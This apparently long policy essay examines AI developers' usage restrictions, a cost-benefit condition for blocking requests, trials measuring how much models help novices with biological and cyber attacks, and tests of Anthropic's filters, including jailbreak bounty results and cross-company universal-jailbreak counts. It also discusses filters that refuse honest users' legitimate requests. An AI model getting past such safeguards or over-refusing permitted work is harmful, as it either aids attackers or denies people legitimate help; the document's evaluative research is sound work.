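Suppose a start-up asks a large model to label 50,000 customer emails as urgent or not urgent, then trains a small classifier on the labels because it will be cheaper to run. Anthropic's help page allows tools that categorise content but forbids using its models' outputs as training targets, which is how the start-up uses the labels. OpenAI probably allows the classifier. Read literally, its ban on competing models would seem to cover the classifier, because the start-up built it to avoid paying for an OpenAI service. But OpenAI presumably means models that other people might choose instead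 of its own, and the exception in its 2023 terms supports that reading, at least if the start-up doesn't sell the classifier.

If the start-up instead trained a small general chatbot for sale, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would all forbid it, even if the chatbot were far too weak to help anyone write malware or grow a virus.

Finally, a university group reads a company's paper on training models to reason and tries to reproduce the method on an open-weights model, which is ordinary scientific practice. OpenAI allows research within its limits on training, but the clause in its education terms has no exemption for academics. If the group has an OpenAI model grade the new model's answers, the outcome depends on what the new model is for. OpenAI would have little reason to object if the group used the model for a few experiments and then deleted it. It could object if the group meant to release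 the model as a free alternative to ChatGPT. Researchers often don't know at the start whether they will release anything.

Anthropic prohibits "reverse engineering training methods". It may mean attempts to work out its secret methods from Claude's answers, but the phrase could also cover published methods. If a research group only asks Claude to debug its training code, none of Claude's outputs become training data. The consumer terms might still apply to a researcher with a personal account, because they mention developing any AI model.

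So the security firm has the clearest route to permission, although its work is the most dangerous of the three. It is least clear whether the university group is allowed to run its experiment, even though the experiment may be harmless and the group may have nothing to sell.

### Do the safeguards get lost in training?

Since November 2026, OpenAI has given a safety reason for its training ban. It argues that capable models need safeguards in proportion to their risks, and that training on its outputs "can transfer capabilities without carrying those safeguards over". Anthropic makes a similar argument on its help page and adds that it can't monitor how people use models trained by others. It puts the safety argument before its commercial one.

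OpenAI's business terms already had a competition clause in 2023, before the company gave a safety reason for it, so safety can't explain the original wording unless OpenAI had it in mind and didn't say so. The safety reason is still plausible, because OpenAI's filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, and nobody can copy them by collecting the model's answers.

A model trained on another model's answers may also learn to refuse what the other refuses, if the answers include refusals. But a company that wants a good programming assistant will mostly collect answers about programming, which contain few refusals, and it can delete those few. The new model might then become much better at writing exploits without learning when to decline.

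To test OpenAI's argument, researchers could take two copies of one base model and train the first on a frontier model's outputs and the second on material from other sources, at the same cost. They could then measure how well each copy performs dangerous tasks and how often it refuses them. The argument would gain support if the first copy became considerably better at dangerous tasks and refused them no more often. The researchers would also need to study real companies, because a rival can add its own filters before release. If companies that train on OpenAI's outputs release models with weaker safeguards than equally capable models from other companies, that would be better evidence for the ban than any laboratory result. OpenAI's policy doesn't cite either kind of evidence.

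A problem with OpenAI's ban on using its models' output to train competing models is that it depends on whether the new model is a substitute for OpenAI's, not on whether it is dangerous. Suppose a company uses that output to train a specialised model for designing proteins, then releases it with no safeguards. If OpenAI sells nothing similar, the training ban may not apply, although the separate ban on weapons development would apply to anyone who built the model for that purpose. A company that used the output to train a general assistant with better safeguards than ChatGPT's would break the training ban.

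The ban also prevents rivals from copying the safeguards. A competitor might want to train its model to refuse requests for help with bombs by having an OpenAI model score its replies. OpenAI's policy forbids this because it includes scores and rewards in its list of prohibited training signals. If the main concern were that safeguards are lost in copying, OpenAI would most want to allow this kind of training.

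OpenAI could reply that being a substitute is a reasonable proxy for being dangerous. A model that can replace a frontier model in general use probably has many of the same dangerous abilities, while an email classifier has none. The proxy is also easier to apply than a full safety test of every customer's project. This is a fair defence of applying the rule to the largest competitors, but it doesn't cover the weak chatbot or the competitor that wants to teach refusals, and OpenAI could exempt both with very little loss of safety. It could also use its case-by-case exceptions to let a well-protected rival train on its outputs, which would be good evidence that it takes the safety reason seriously.

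### Limits based on location and ownership

Anthropic gives both kinds of reason for its regional and ownership rule. In September 2025, the company extended its regional ban to subsidiaries abroad, which companies from China and other unsupported regions had been using to reach Claude. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese companies had set up subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls on US technology.

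Anthropic's security argument is that some governments can compel companies to cooperate, so an application built with Claude may end up serving a hostile military. Its competitive argument is that companies under those governments could use distillation to improve their own AI and "compete globally with trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. Anthropic presents this as a national concern, but it is one of the companies that would face the competition.

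On the five points, the rule shares features with both columns of the table. The people it is meant to protect include possible targets of foreign armies and spies, as well as Anthropic's shareholders. But it doesn't forbid any particular act. A Singaporean design studio owned by a Shanghai company may not use Claude even to lay out a restaurant menu, though the work is lawful, harmless and no threat to Anthropic's business. The studio can't gain access by behaving well, either. Anthropic argues that companies under such laws find it hard to resist pressure, whatever their employees would prefer.

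The cost of the rule is some evidence that Anthropic takes the security reason seriously. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025), an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". But the figure doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company might also give up sales now if it feared a strong Chinese competitor in a few years.

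The current version of the rule took effect on 12 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), it excludes anyone in an unsupported region and any organisation headquartered or legally registered there. It also excludes an organisation if people or organisations in such a region control it or hold a majority stake. Anthropic calls this a clarification. That seems right for control, which the 2025 announcement already mentioned, but the 50% test in that announcement referred only to companies as owners. A firm in Singapore is now clearly ineligible if a person in Shanghai owns 60% of it.

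Customers must also apply the rule to the end users of their products, because Anthropic forbids customers to give anyone access that would break it.

As written, the rule depends on where people are and who controls a company, not on citizenship. A Chinese citizen who lives in France and works for a French company should be able to use Claude. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users described losing their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. These reports are too few to show whether Anthropic treats a passport as a sign of where someone lives or whether the users who lost access were in China at the time.

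## The case for restriction and the experiments on misuse

A filter that blocks dangerous requests also blocks harmless ones that look the same, so the main argument for restricting a model compares the harm prevented with the value lost. A developer should block a class of requests when

q·u·H > (1 − q)·b

In this condition, q is the share of requests in the class that are malicious, and H is the harm of a successful misuse. The uplift, u, is the part of that harm that the model adds beyond what the person could have caused by other means, and b is the value of a legitimate request. The left side is the average harm that blocking prevents per request, and the right side is the average benefit it destroys.

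In an experiment, u can be pictured as the change in an attacker's chance of success. If 5 in 100 attackers would succeed with a search engine and 15 in 100 with the model, u is 0.1.

As a hypothetical example of this condition, suppose one request in 100,000 is malicious, u is 0.1, and a success does $10 million of damage. Blocking then prevents an average of $10 of harm per request. Because nearly all requests are legitimate, 1 − q is close to 1, so blocking is worthwhile if a legitimate request is worth less than about $10. If the developer verifies its customers, and the malicious share among those who pass is one-tenth as large, the threshold for them falls to about $1. The developer should then refuse requests worth $5 each when they come from the general public but allow them from verified customers.

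| Invented case | q | u | H | Block if a legitimate request is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | $10 million | $10 |
| Verified customers | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | $10 million | $1 |
| Another model gives most of the same help | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | $10 million | $1 |
| Rare catastrophe | 1 in 1 billion | 0.01 | $1 trillion | $10 |

The first and last cases give the same answer, but a developer could know much more about the first. It might estimate how many of its customers are fraudsters by investigating a sample of accounts. It can't measure a share of one in a billion, and a tenfold error in q changes the answer tenfold. For catastrophes, the condition mostly helps locate a disagreement. Two people may agree on how bad a pandemic would be and still differ on whether a chatbot makes one more likely.

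The condition also assumes that the filter stops every request in the class. If half of the attackers' requests get through but none of the honest users' do, blocking in the first case prevents only $5 of harm per request, at the same cost to the honest users.

Outsiders know little about q or H. In *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative argues that Anthropic's reports of attempted misuse have settled whether anyone would try. The reports do show that q is above zero, but they cover only the attempts Anthropic caught, not those it missed. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) observes that developers and government testing institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern, but that doesn't provide an estimate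 of H.

Researchers can estimate u without waiting for an attack by giving some people a model and others only the internet. Most of these experiments concern biology.

### Novices in a laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to run experiments successfully.

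In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus they made was one that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Staff gave them goals and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions.

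The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference. The data are compatible with models doing anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to raising it 2.6-fold.

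Some of the detailed results suggested a benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group succeeded about six days sooner, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

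The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is decent evidence against a huge effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

The number of extra successes matters more to the condition than the ratio does. The pooled analysis gave a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying this to the internet group's 6.6% success rate gives a u of about 0.02, with an interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.09. With the other invented numbers from the first case, blocking would prevent about $2 of harm per request, but the figure could range from nothing to $9. Even if a developer knew q and H exactly, it couldn't decide much with so wide a range.

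One explanation for why such capable models helped so little is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a thing and can't easily get from text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause when they and a colleague reviewed the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA task, participants had to pick the right pieces from a set of 17 and choose a method for joining them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the model group who ordered materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having ordered the right ones, but many had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong pieces and four more were using the wrong method.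 Of the remaining 29, who could have succeeded, 12 did.

As many as 41% of the people who began the physical work with a sound plan completed it. The others might have done worse even with a sound plan, because people who notice a model's mistakes may also be more careful in the laboratory. Still, bad advice seems to explain a good part of the failure. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. A larger effect is therefore more likely now, but only a repeat of the trial could show it.

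Tacit knowledge may be a weak barrier. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Hong and colleagues' results offer some support, because more than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive, a skill people usually learn from a mentor. But this complicates the case for restricting models, because a model can't add much to a skill that beginners can pick up from free videos.

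Other laboratory evidence is thinner. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that compared inexperienced staff with and without a model. According to Hong and colleagues, earlier hands-on studies were mostly short or had at most ten participants. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, mentions internal studies in which novices with a model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more succeeded more often. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and didn't find it. The institute gives no success rates and doesn't say how people without a model did, so its studies can't provide a value for u.

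### Written answers and attack plans

Models have shown much larger effects when the whole task can be done at a desk. The AI Security Institute had non-experts write laboratory instructions for viral recovery (producing live virus from genetic material). Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set (interval 2.8 to 7.9) as those with only the internet. A ratio of odds looks bigger than a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, this ratio would mean that 54% of the model group did. That would still be a u of 0.34 for writing the instructions.

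In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology problems. They gave 57 people questions, coding tasks and a virus-design exercise, some of which allowed up to 13 hours of work. On three of the four sets for which they had expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

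The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The comparison between novices is better but only partly randomised. The 47 participants who did the coding and design tasks were randomly assigned. The other ten, who did most of the question-answering, alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. Some participants also had experience in testing AI models, which most beginners lack. Even so, an effect this large is hard to attribute to the design alone.

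*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial, conducted for Amazon, of an unreleased model. The researchers recruited 527 people with limited training and asked them to play a fictional attacker planning either a biological, chemical or radiological attack with at least 100 casualties or the smuggling of nuclear material. One group used only a search engine, and another had the model from the start. A third planned with the search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model's help.

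Gupta and colleagues set a demanding test for "material uplift". The model had to raise at least one score by a tenth of its range, the rise had to be statistically significant, and both conditions had to hold for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans passed. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. The experts put the average chance that a model-assisted biological plan would deliver its weapon at about 7%, compared with 23% for radiological plans. Amazon added training and filters against radiological misuse before wider release, and the model then stayed under the threshold in a second test.

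A test can find "no material uplift" even when u is above zero. Under Amazon's rule, a nine-point rise in the estimated chance of success wouldn't count as material. That rise would make u 0.09 in the condition, and blocking would prevent $9 of harm per request in the first invented case. The rule is a sensible protection against false alarms, but a company deciding whether to restrict biology questions would also need to know the size of the effects that fell below the threshold. The estimates of success are guesses, because nobody carried out the plans.

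Anthropic's early trials with novices were much smaller. Zhang and colleagues say they typically had 8 to 10 participants, but note that such a trial helped persuade Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. In 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which 33 PhD-level biologists worked on virology and catastrophic scenarios. Participants with access to its models averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

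### Why the biology trials disagree

The kind of work explains most of the gap between Hong's and Zhang's results. Their participants used many of the same models in the same year, yet one team found roughly no effect on finished laboratory work and the other found a fourfold effect on answers. Scientists with no harmful intent may see a similar gap. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall describes a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

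This can't explain why Amazon found no material uplift in biology, since its participants also worked in writing. They may have had a weaker model, as they used one unreleased system while Zhang's participants could choose among several leading ones. They also had a different task. Zhang's participants answered questions with one correct answer, which a model may be able to supply directly. Amazon's wrote plans with many stages, and graders could mark a plan down for a mistake at any of them. Amazon's strict threshold probably contributed too.

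The age of the models matters when comparing results across years. Gupta and colleagues recount an experiment by the think tank RAND, published in 2024, in which 15 small teams planned biological attacks and those with a model did no better than those without. It used models from the summer of 2023 and is now of historical interest. The mid-2025 trials are also becoming dated. Newer results mostly come from tests of models without human participants, which can't provide a value for u. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to alter the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated automated laboratory. If real laboratories become that automated, a novice's lack of manual skill may matter much less.

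Participants' skill affects u. Experts can tell when a model is wrong, whereas Hong and colleagues suspect that their novices often couldn't. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were wasting some of the help. Experts also start with a higher chance of success. Raising a 40% chance by half adds 20 percentage points, while raising a 1% chance by half adds only half a point. A trial with novices may therefore miss the people whose chance of success a model would raise most. There are far fewer experts than novices, though, so q may be smaller for them.

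Trials also differ in whether the model's safeguards were on. Trials with safeguards off, such as Hong and colleagues', estimate the harm that a restriction could prevent, whereas trials with them on estimate the harm that remains despite the restriction, which is the wrong figure to put into the condition. Zhang's participants used models with safeguards, but 89.6% of them reported little difficulty in getting information with possible harmful uses. Either the safeguards of 2025 were poor or most of the questions were too ordinary to trigger them, so Zhang's estimate is probably close to what it would have been with the safeguards off.

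Together, the trials are fairly good evidence that by mid-2025 models gave novices substantial help with the written part of dangerous biology. They don't establish how much of that help would carry over to laboratory work. Probably more of it would now than in 2025, since the models give better advice, but nobody has published a trial of similar size with 2026 models.

### Hacking with a model's help

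A model can carry out a cyberattack itself, because the whole job takes place on computers. An unskilled person who hands over the entire task might therefore do about as well as the model. This makes tests of a model working alone more informative about hacking than about biology.

In the AI Security Institute's tests, the best models of early 2024 completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, which need less than a year's experience. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models completed half. In spring 2025, a model completed an expert-level task for the first time, a task that usually requires ten years' experience. The results depend partly on how hard the testers try. The institute raised one model's success rate by nearly ten percentage points by giving it better tools and instructions.

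A person with no training would complete very few apprentice-level tasks with a search engine, so u for a single such task could be close to 0.5. It would be much lower for a whole attack, which has many stages. A model with a 50% chance of completing each of five stages would complete all five about 3% of the time. The institute also built a network of computers to imitate a real target. Models were increasingly able to complete the easiest of its first three stages, but rarely completed the other two.

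The length of task that models could handle doubled roughly every eight months, from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. If that trend has continued, current models can handle tasks about four times as long, so the 2025 success rates are best read as a lower limit.

When Anthropic compared Fable 5 with weaker models over the June shutdown, it was in effect measuring u with other models as the "other means", and it found that u was almost zero. But some of those models were Anthropic's own, so it could restrict them too. To judge a restriction on all its models, Anthropic would have to compare them with what an attacker could get elsewhere. It would also have to include harder tasks, because easy ones can't reveal what only the strongest model can do.

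Trials with human hackers are scarce. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI system to attempt exercises from a national competition. The study had one participant and no comparison group, so it can show how a beginner learns to work with such a system but can't be used to estimate u. It also doesn't show how much a competent criminal would gain. Such a person may already be able to write an exploit and want the model only to write dozens more quickly. That could do a lot of damage, but a test of whether a task is possible wouldn't detect it.

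### Can attackers use an open-weights model instead?

If an attacker can download an equally good model, blocking requests to a closed one achieves little. This objection has some support. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap between the best closed and open models at four to eight months. It also found that people can remove the refusals trained into an open model with few resources. The condition counts the open model among the other means, so u shrinks to whatever the closed model adds beyond the open one. As the third row of the table shows, if u falls from 0.1 to 0.01, blocking prevents $1 of harm per request instead of $10.

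The usual reply is that a delay is worth having. If open models are six months behind, a restriction on a new ability keeps it from most attackers for about six months, and by then the leading models will be more capable. The value of the delay depends on how people use it. A software company can fix the flaws that a new model finds and send out an update within weeks. Six months is much less useful against a new pathogen, since developing a vaccine and making enough of it often takes longer.

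The reply also implies that a developer should review its restrictions as open models improve. Within months, a ban that was justified when introduced may only inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic's cryptography ban, for example, has no end date.

A second problem with the open-weights objection is that it is a better argument against relying on one company's rules than against having any rules. Suppose five developers all offer the same dangerous help. Each can truthfully argue that its own restriction would achieve nothing, because attackers would go to the other four, yet the five together could prevent a great deal of harm. So the right u may be close to zero for a single company's decision but large for an industry agreement or a law.

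Open developers could join such an agreement to some extent. The AI Security Institute reports early evidence that leaving harmful material out of a model's training data can prevent the model from learning some dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, though it is unclear how well this works in practice.

Withholding a tool may also fail if others can rebuild it. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether general-purpose models can recreate specialised biological software from limited public information. Some developers of such software withhold details to prevent misuse. If coding agents can fill in those details, withholding them offers less protection, and general-purpose models need stronger safeguards.

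### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Honest users tend to obey the rules, while attackers lie about their purpose or look for a way around the filter. A restriction may therefore deprive a hospital's security team of help and only slow down the gang attacking the hospital. In that case, b in the condition is large, and the filter stops a smaller share of malicious requests than of legitimate ones.

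The objection is strongest in cybersecurity. When a defender finds a flaw and the software's maker repairs it, everyone who installs the update is protected, so one legitimate request may be worth far more to the public than to the person who made it. Legitimate biology can be valuable too. OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio used GPT-5 to make a standard method for copying DNA 79 times as efficient over several rounds of real experiments. A filter that blocked such work would cost much more than the $10 in the invented example.

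Supporters of restriction can answer that the developer should define the class of requests more narrowly. Few legitimate users need instructions for spreading a nerve agent, so b is small for that class and blocking is easy to justify. The AI Security Institute similarly observes that misuse may be easier to guard against without hurting other users when few innocent requests resemble it. This reply works well for chemical weapons but poorly for software flaws, where defenders and attackers need the same information.

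Verified access is the better answer for requests about software flaws, but it won't reach every defender. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have no employer or credentials to show, yet their request may be among the most valuable of these. A developer that counts only its verified customers will underestimate how much its filter hinders defenders.

### Who should decide?

Some objections would stand even if everyone agreed on the numbers. One is that private companies shouldn't decide what people may learn. Anthropic's cryptography ban affects mathematicians who have broken no law and had no say in it. As people learn more through a few AI models, a refusal by one of them comes closer to removing a book from the library.

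A developer can reply that declining to help isn't censorship, because people can still use a library, and a chemistry tutor who refuses to explain how to make a bomb doesn't violate the student's rights. This is a fair point about a single company with competitors, but it is less convincing if all the leading companies refuse the same questions. A restriction also prevents the most harm when they all refuse.

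The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic blocked several worrying biology projects voluntarily and that no legal guardrails exist against such uses. If so, removing the company's rules would leave the decision to whoever typed the request, not to the public. The objection seems to support public rules for the most dangerous requests, with a right of appeal, more than it supports having no restrictions. A law would have its own problems, since a government may also have bad reasons for wanting to stop people from learning things.

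A related objection is that restrictions concentrate power. The developer keeps the unrestricted model and chooses which customers can use it, so large companies and government agencies can end up with abilities that their critics and smaller rivals lack. Anthropic's less restricted Mythos 5 is an example. The condition doesn't account for this, because b measures the value of a request to society regardless of who receives it.

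One reply is that releasing everything wouldn't make people equal, since a state or a large company can run thousands of copies of a model and most people can't. Another is that open criteria for verified access would spread the benefits more widely. Both replies have some merit, but neither addresses misuse by the developer or its favoured customers. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, written for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases. An acceptable use policy mainly binds customers, so someone other than the developer would have to enforce limits on the developer's own use.

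## Tests of the filters that enforce the rules

A use restriction can prevent harm without hindering honest users much only if the developer can identify forbidden requests and its filters rarely block legitimate ones. Anthropic has published measurements of both for its filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Outside testers have measured how easily attackers can get past several companies' filters.

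### What happens to a request

A chemist at a pesticide company might ask Claude how an insecticide affects the nervous system. Some insecticides act on the body in the same way as nerve agents, so this ordinary question comes close to a forbidden subject.

One defence is training the model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful. Refusing takes no extra computing because the model is already running. But a jailbreak can defeat this defence completely, so developers add classifiers that a user has to get past separately.

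*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) described an early version of Anthropic's filters. One classifier read the prompt and another read the reply as the model wrote it, so the system could cut off an answer partway through. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of harmful and permissible kinds of content. When a new threat appears, the company can revise the list and generate new examples.

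*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt because a reply can look harmless on its own. A probe, which is a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, first checks every exchange. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines it, and the system combines the two scores.

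Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. At those rates, a million requests would lead to about 55,000 second-stage checks and 500 refusals. The chemist's question could easily be among the 55,000 and, less probably, among the 500. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic, such as whether the exchange is about biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak.

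After a refusal, the chemist may see a notice that the system has blocked the request or, on Fable 5, an answer from a weaker model. Customers whom Anthropic has approved for such work may get looser filters.

Reviewers and automated systems can later examine the whole conversation and the account's history. They may find that the chemist has asked about insecticides every week for a year, which suggests the flag was a mistake, or that a new account has asked only about toxicity and ventilation systems. A warning or ban would normally follow from this slower review, not from a single flag.

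### Anthropic's tests of its own filters

The 2025 system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which Cunningham and colleagues, who all work at Anthropic, say limited its practical use. Further testing also found ways around it. The researchers rebuilt it as a baseline and compared it with three newer designs.

For each design, testers in a bounty programme tried to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. AI models graded each answer against a checklist for that question. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many checklist points as an answer from a model without safeguards. A jailbreak counted as a serious breach if it worked on more than five questions, and as universal if it worked on all eight.

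| Design | Attempts | Serious breaches | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (rebuilt 2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Prompt and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

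The fall in cost is the clearest result. If the rebuilt design still added 23% to the cost of running the model, the final one would add less than 1%. This is a guess, because Cunningham and colleagues report the costs of the four designs relative to each other, not to the cost of running the model. Still, a developer could hardly cite cost as a reason not to have such a filter.

The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original 2025 system, but their own rebuilt version refused only 0.073%. The final design also refused slightly more than the two before it.

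There is even weaker evidence that the final design is harder to beat. Its testers spent about 1,736 hours and found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to discover. That is 0.005 breaches per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the rebuilt 2025 design. But with only one breach, the true rate could be as high as about 0.028, so chance could explain the whole difference. The comparison is also rough because the designs guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards.

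The counts of zero universal jailbreaks also need some caution, because expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme therefore seems to show fairly well what a determined amateur can do, but it underestimates the best attackers.

The effort needed to beat a filter is probably the most useful measure of its strength. The four universal jailbreaks for the rebuilt 2025 design took an average of 27 hours each, and the one for the next design took 100 hours. A filter that takes a skilled person a week or more to beat will stop many people who would only have tried for an evening. It offers much less protection if whoever beats it posts the method online, so the developer also has to notice and repair the weakness quickly. Anthropic pays outsiders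 who report vulnerabilities in its classifiers, which gives people who find one a reason not to post it.

A jailbreak that gets past the filter may also make the model less accurate, which reduces the uplift an attacker gets. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of the attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. The large gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

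The tests focus on jailbreaks that work across many questions. This makes sense for weapons, since anyone building one would need many answers, but it fits hacking less well, because a criminal may need only one exploit. The bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 produced working code for a single vulnerability.

### What outside testers found

The US and UK governments' testing institutes found leading models highly vulnerable to jailbreaks in 2024, according to *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025). That finding no longer describes current models, which differ more from company to company in how well they resist jailbreaks.

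Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, compared four models from different companies in July 2026. They work with the research organisation FAR.AI, which had earlier helped Anthropic test versions of its classifiers. They collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from public sources, and generated 1,000 combinations of them at random and another 500 with expert guidance. They tested the combinations on requests about threats in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one field.

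| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided combinations worked on Grok. Timm and colleagues write that developers could prevent such failures with publicly described methods that other companies already use. If so, the differences between companies reflect their effort on safeguards more than technical limits.

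The experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on Grok 4.3 and none on the next version, Grok 4.5. In each of the other four fields, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

Someone may still be able to jailbreak Claude and GPT despite their clean results, because Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to how a particular model responds, which are often more powerful. Anthropic had also put Fable 5 back on sale less than two weeks before the test with unusually cautious filters, so some of its good result may have come from refusing honest users' requests. The figures in the table don't show whether this happened, since a model that refused every question about chemistry or computers would get a perfect score.

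Neither research group's count distinguishes well between jailbreaks that release something dangerous and those that release something an attacker could find elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic co-founded, has proposed a severity scale that would make this distinction. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the system that security professionals use to rate software flaws. The scale grades a jailbreak on how much ability it gives the user, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything the June bypass unlocked, that jailbreak would score low on the ability it gives the user.

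Outsiders can test filters only if developers allow it, or at least don't close their accounts for trying. The UK's AI Security Institute was among those who attacked versions of Anthropic's classifiers during their development. But Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported in September that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model. Anthropic has meanwhile given other evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access similar to an employee's. These evaluators may learn more than the institute could, but Anthropic chose them and could later choose others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers vary widely in how much they share about their safeguards, and those that share the least may well be the ones that nobody outside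 tests.

### Why most flags are wrong

When malicious sessions are rare, even a very accurate filter can be wrong about nearly every session it flags. Suppose 10 sessions in a million are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of honest sessions. It will catch 9 or 10 malicious sessions but also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be correct.

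In general, the share of flags that are right is

q·s / (q·s + (1 − q)·f)

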